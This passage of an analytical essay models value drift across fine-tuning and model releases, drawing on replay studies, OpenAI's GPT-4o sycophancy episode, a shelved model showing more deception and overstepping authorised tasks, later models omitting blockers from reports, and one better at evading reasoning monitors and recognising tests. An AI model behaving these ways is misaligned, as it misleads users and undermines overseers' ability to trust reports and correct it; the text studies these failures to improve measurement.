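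However, replay does not always help. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that replay shares of 1% and 10% had little effect alone in a model with 1 billion weights. Marek and colleagues found that replay cannot prevent forgetting in a model with no spare capacity. After they trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of text, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. This limit comes from the model's capacity, not from a balance between damage and repair, and larger models trained on less text had room for both languages.

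### Does the required dose grow?

Under the two-rate balance, a share x of behaviour stays intact if r = ux/(1 − x) at every update. The amount of replay per update should therefore rise with the damage each update does, but not with the number of updates already made, so total replay would grow in proportion to the number of updates.

The first part has some support. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested whether models with 9 billion weights kept a reasoning skill during later training. Replaying 2 examples in every batch of 32 prevented loss of the skill during 60 gentle updates. The same share reduced but did not prevent the loss of skill during 20 updates at three times the learning rate.

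In Bethune and colleagues' formula, 1 + Bp must grow as D^(β/α) to keep forgetting constant, and the exponent is between 0.19 and 0.60 for all 12 kinds of text. Ten times as much fine-tuning data would raise the required replay share from 1% to 2.8% for scientific papers and from 1% to 3.6% for computer code. The share grows more slowly than the dataset, but the total amount of replay grows faster than the dataset because it is a larger share of more data.

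There is little evidence on how the number of updates affects replay's effectiveness. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on four tasks in a row, such as adding and sorting digits, and self-generated replay preserved its accuracy on all four. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the attack success rate at or below its starting level by using the same 500 examples for each of three tasks. Across SafeAnchor's five domains, a constant 10% of safety data slowed the decline in safety but did not stop it. Under the theory, a constant share should eventually stop the decline, but five updates may be too few to tell. No one seems to have varied both the amount of stored data and the number of updates.

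The information budget also predicts that the dose should grow with the number of independent behaviours. Refusals appear to need much less than one example each. *Unforgotten Safety* tests hundreds of different harmful requests, and 50 stored examples protected nearly all of the refusals, which would not have been possible if each one needed its own repair. This supports the view that many refusals share a mechanism.

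Protecting a model's behaviour on one kind of text does not always protect it on another. Shi and colleagues applied the same KL penalty to different kinds of text and found that instruction-following scores fell by 43 points when the penalty was applied to answers from the new task, by 14 when it was applied to text the model wrote without a prompt, and by 3 when it was applied to answers to general instructions. A store of refusals might therefore do little to preserve honesty or resistance to flattery. To test this, researchers would need to add one kind of behaviour to the store at a time and measure how many further examples each one requires.

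## Updates to deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update weakened the model's resistance to flattering users, and the new version also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's two accounts of the episode describe value drift on a scale that laboratory experiments can't reproduce, but they include no controlled comparison to isolate the cause.

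### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the details. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

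In genetic terms, this is relaxed selection, because the pressure keeping a harmful trait rare weakened. The update probably also selected for flattery, since users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The formula for KL-penalised training can separate the two effects. Suppose a reference model gives candid and flattering answers equally often, the KL penalty's weight β is 0.25, and the main signal rates candid answers 0.5 points higher. The trained model is then candid 88% of the time. Reducing the main signal's weight to 60%, with nothing favouring flattery, lowers this to 77%. Giving the other 40% to ratings that favour flattery by 0.5 points lowers it to 60%. OpenAI's accounts include no figures that would show how much each effect contributed.

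Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI suspects that the changes together made the model sycophantic. The load formula and the two-rate balance both leave out such interactions.

The combined update also scored generally well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

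Flattery was therefore much like the undetectable flaws in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, where s = 0. The user trial may even have favoured it. Users' approval had helped to train the model and then to decide whether to release it, so the trial was a poor check on a bias in the training signal.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the written instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring this earlier checkpoint undid the update's improvements along with its damage. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch.

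OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". To establish the cause, it would have to train the same base model with and without the ratings, keeping everything else the same. The episode can't provide a value for u either, because OpenAI gave no rates of sycophancy before and after the update. It is also a single case that became public because it went badly wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often updates cause drift.

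### Selection between whole models

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, including more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

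A release decision resembles natural selection more closely than a reward does, because it keeps or rejects a whole model. It provides at most one bit of information, and only 0.47 bits on average if a developer shelves one model in ten. That is enough to keep a bad model away from users but not to identify which of its behaviours need repair. Shelving a model also discards its improvements, just as selection in an asexual population removes good alleles that share a genome with bad ones.

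Developers can apply this kind of selection before release too. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model.

Selection before release can make released models look more stable than the training that produced them. Suppose that training changes the alignment score by −2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the developer releases only candidates that score at least as high as their predecessors. About a third would pass, and these would score 3.3 points higher than their predecessors on average. The public would see steady improvement even though training usually did damage. A series of releases shows the combined effect of damage, repair and selection, so calculating u also requires results for the rejected models.

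OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. As with GPT-4o's system prompt, this changed the product's behaviour but not the model's weights, so a record of the product's behaviour could hide drift in the model.

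In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further findings from OpenAI's system card, the safety testing document that accompanies a release. Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Unrelated changes would produce gains on some measures and losses on others. A trade-off could too, if training a model to finish its work also made it less willing to admit that it had been blocked. Two models are too few to distinguish these explanations.

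A later post by Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that users' reactions to Astra were mostly negative. Mowshowitz found Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which was not always what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but it resembles a result from Eicher's simulations, in which selection by an imperfect test raised test scores without raising true value.

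### Can system cards measure drift?

OpenAI updates its models often enough to provide frequent measurements. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna and another dated 29 October, about three weeks after the first. Measuring drift, however, requires the same tests each time, and the tests change. The contents lists of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, differ within less than two months:

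| Test | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 7 October | GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to challenging prompts | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Respecting warnings | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Safe behaviour in agent tasks | Listed | – | Listed |
| Leaving a decoy alone during difficult hacking problems | Listed | – | Listed |
| MentalHealthBench | – | Listed | Listed |

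*Selected entries from the contents lists of OpenAI's documents.*

Some of the gaps may reflect differences between the models. A change in one test's name is harder to interpret. The September card has a test called "Coding Deception", while OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the card for Sol and Luna have one called "Blocker Deception". If OpenAI only renamed the test, its results can be compared across the cards, but if it replaced the test, a difference between September and November could come from the new questions.

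Running an old model on a new test solves this problem. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a rate of 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in deployment, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement on one behaviour. But tests inspired by earlier failures tend to favour newer models, because developers choose behaviours the old model is known to do badly on, and may then train the new one to avoid them. A set of such tests could show constant progress while untested behaviours got worse.

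A better design compares dated versions of one deployed model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does this for an October 2025 update meant to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. OpenAI reports that the update reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80%. Because the update targeted those responses, the reduction measures deliberate repair. Measuring drift would require the same comparison for behaviours the update was not meant to change.

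Test conditions also have to stay the same between releases. Kaplan's damaged Qwen model looked unchanged only when it reasoned before answering, so a developer who changed the reasoning setting could create apparent drift or conceal real drift. For its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran all safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use. Even fixed conditions may not be enough if newer models are better at recognising tests, since the same questions would then reveal less about how the models behave in ordinary use.

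### Restarts and lineages

Even a perfect series of tests would not measure accumulated damage unless each model descended from the one before. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT by May 2025. Each involved new post-training, which covers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pre-trained base model, which would make the updates more like siblings than successive generations.

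The starting point of each update makes a large difference when there are many updates. Suppose each update breaks 5% of intact behaviour and nothing repairs the damage. After ten updates, about 60% is intact if each model starts from the last, compared with 95% if each starts from the same undamaged checkpoint. A pre-trained base has no alignment training to damage, so a developer who restarts from one must install all the safe behaviour again and may fail to install some of it.

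Developers can also stop and resume a single run. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for Astra and kept larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions on hold longer. It restarted one of these larger runs on 28 August 2026, under new safety and security requirements. Version numbers are therefore a poor guide to ancestry. GPT-6.2 may not descend from the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the two could share an earlier checkpoint.

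Drift can still accumulate across restarts because the training method carries over. If OpenAI had kept the new ratings signal, every later model could have become sycophantic, even if its starting weights were not. Behaviour can also pass from one model to the next through training text. OpenAI trains models on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, so a slightly flattering model could write slightly flattering examples for its successor.

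Training methods are easy to separate into parts, unlike weights. OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them, so after a failure it can keep one adjustment, such as fresher data, and drop another, such as ratings. This is a form of recombination, so the strict limits on asexual populations may not apply to a series of releases that restart from a common base.

### Family trees of open models

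Ancestry is easier to trace among open models, because developers often record which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, but only 40,922 chains of two successive fine-tunes and 10,965 chains of three. About 6% of these fine-tuned models therefore have at least three recorded rounds of fine-tuning behind them, so this record contains few of the long sequences in which the balance between damage and repair matters most.

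Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, language and task, as its DNA. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two children of one parent were more alike, on average, than a parent and its child, which is not what random mutation would produce.

In a simple geometric model, fine-tuning moves every child a distance a in a shared direction and a distance b in a random direction of its own. The squared distance is then a² + b² between parent and child, and 2b² between siblings. Siblings are closer to each other than to their parent only if a is larger than b, which means that most of the change is shared and the average cosine similarity between their changes, c, is above 0.5. If a model's values changed this consistently over successive updates, a moving KL reference would give little protection.

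Individual traits also changed in consistent directions. The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of cases, and 84% of those changes followed a single ordering of the 20 most common licences. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms. The stated task changed in 23% of cases. Models also moved from supporting many languages towards English alone, and a child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's.

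The metadata record what developers write about their models, not how the models behave. A model could lose its safety documentation and still refuse harmful requests, or keep the documentation and stop refusing them. Some of the similarity between siblings may also come from software that fills in the same text, since about 30% of derivative models have documentation containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

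Researchers could still use the family trees to study safety by running the same tests of refusal, honesty and flattery on a base model, several of its children and the longer chains that descend from them. Comparing parents with their children would give values of u for fine-tuning as developers practise it, and comparing siblings would show whether different developers' updates damage the same behaviours. The sample would be biased, because developers choose which models to publish and which to fine-tune again.
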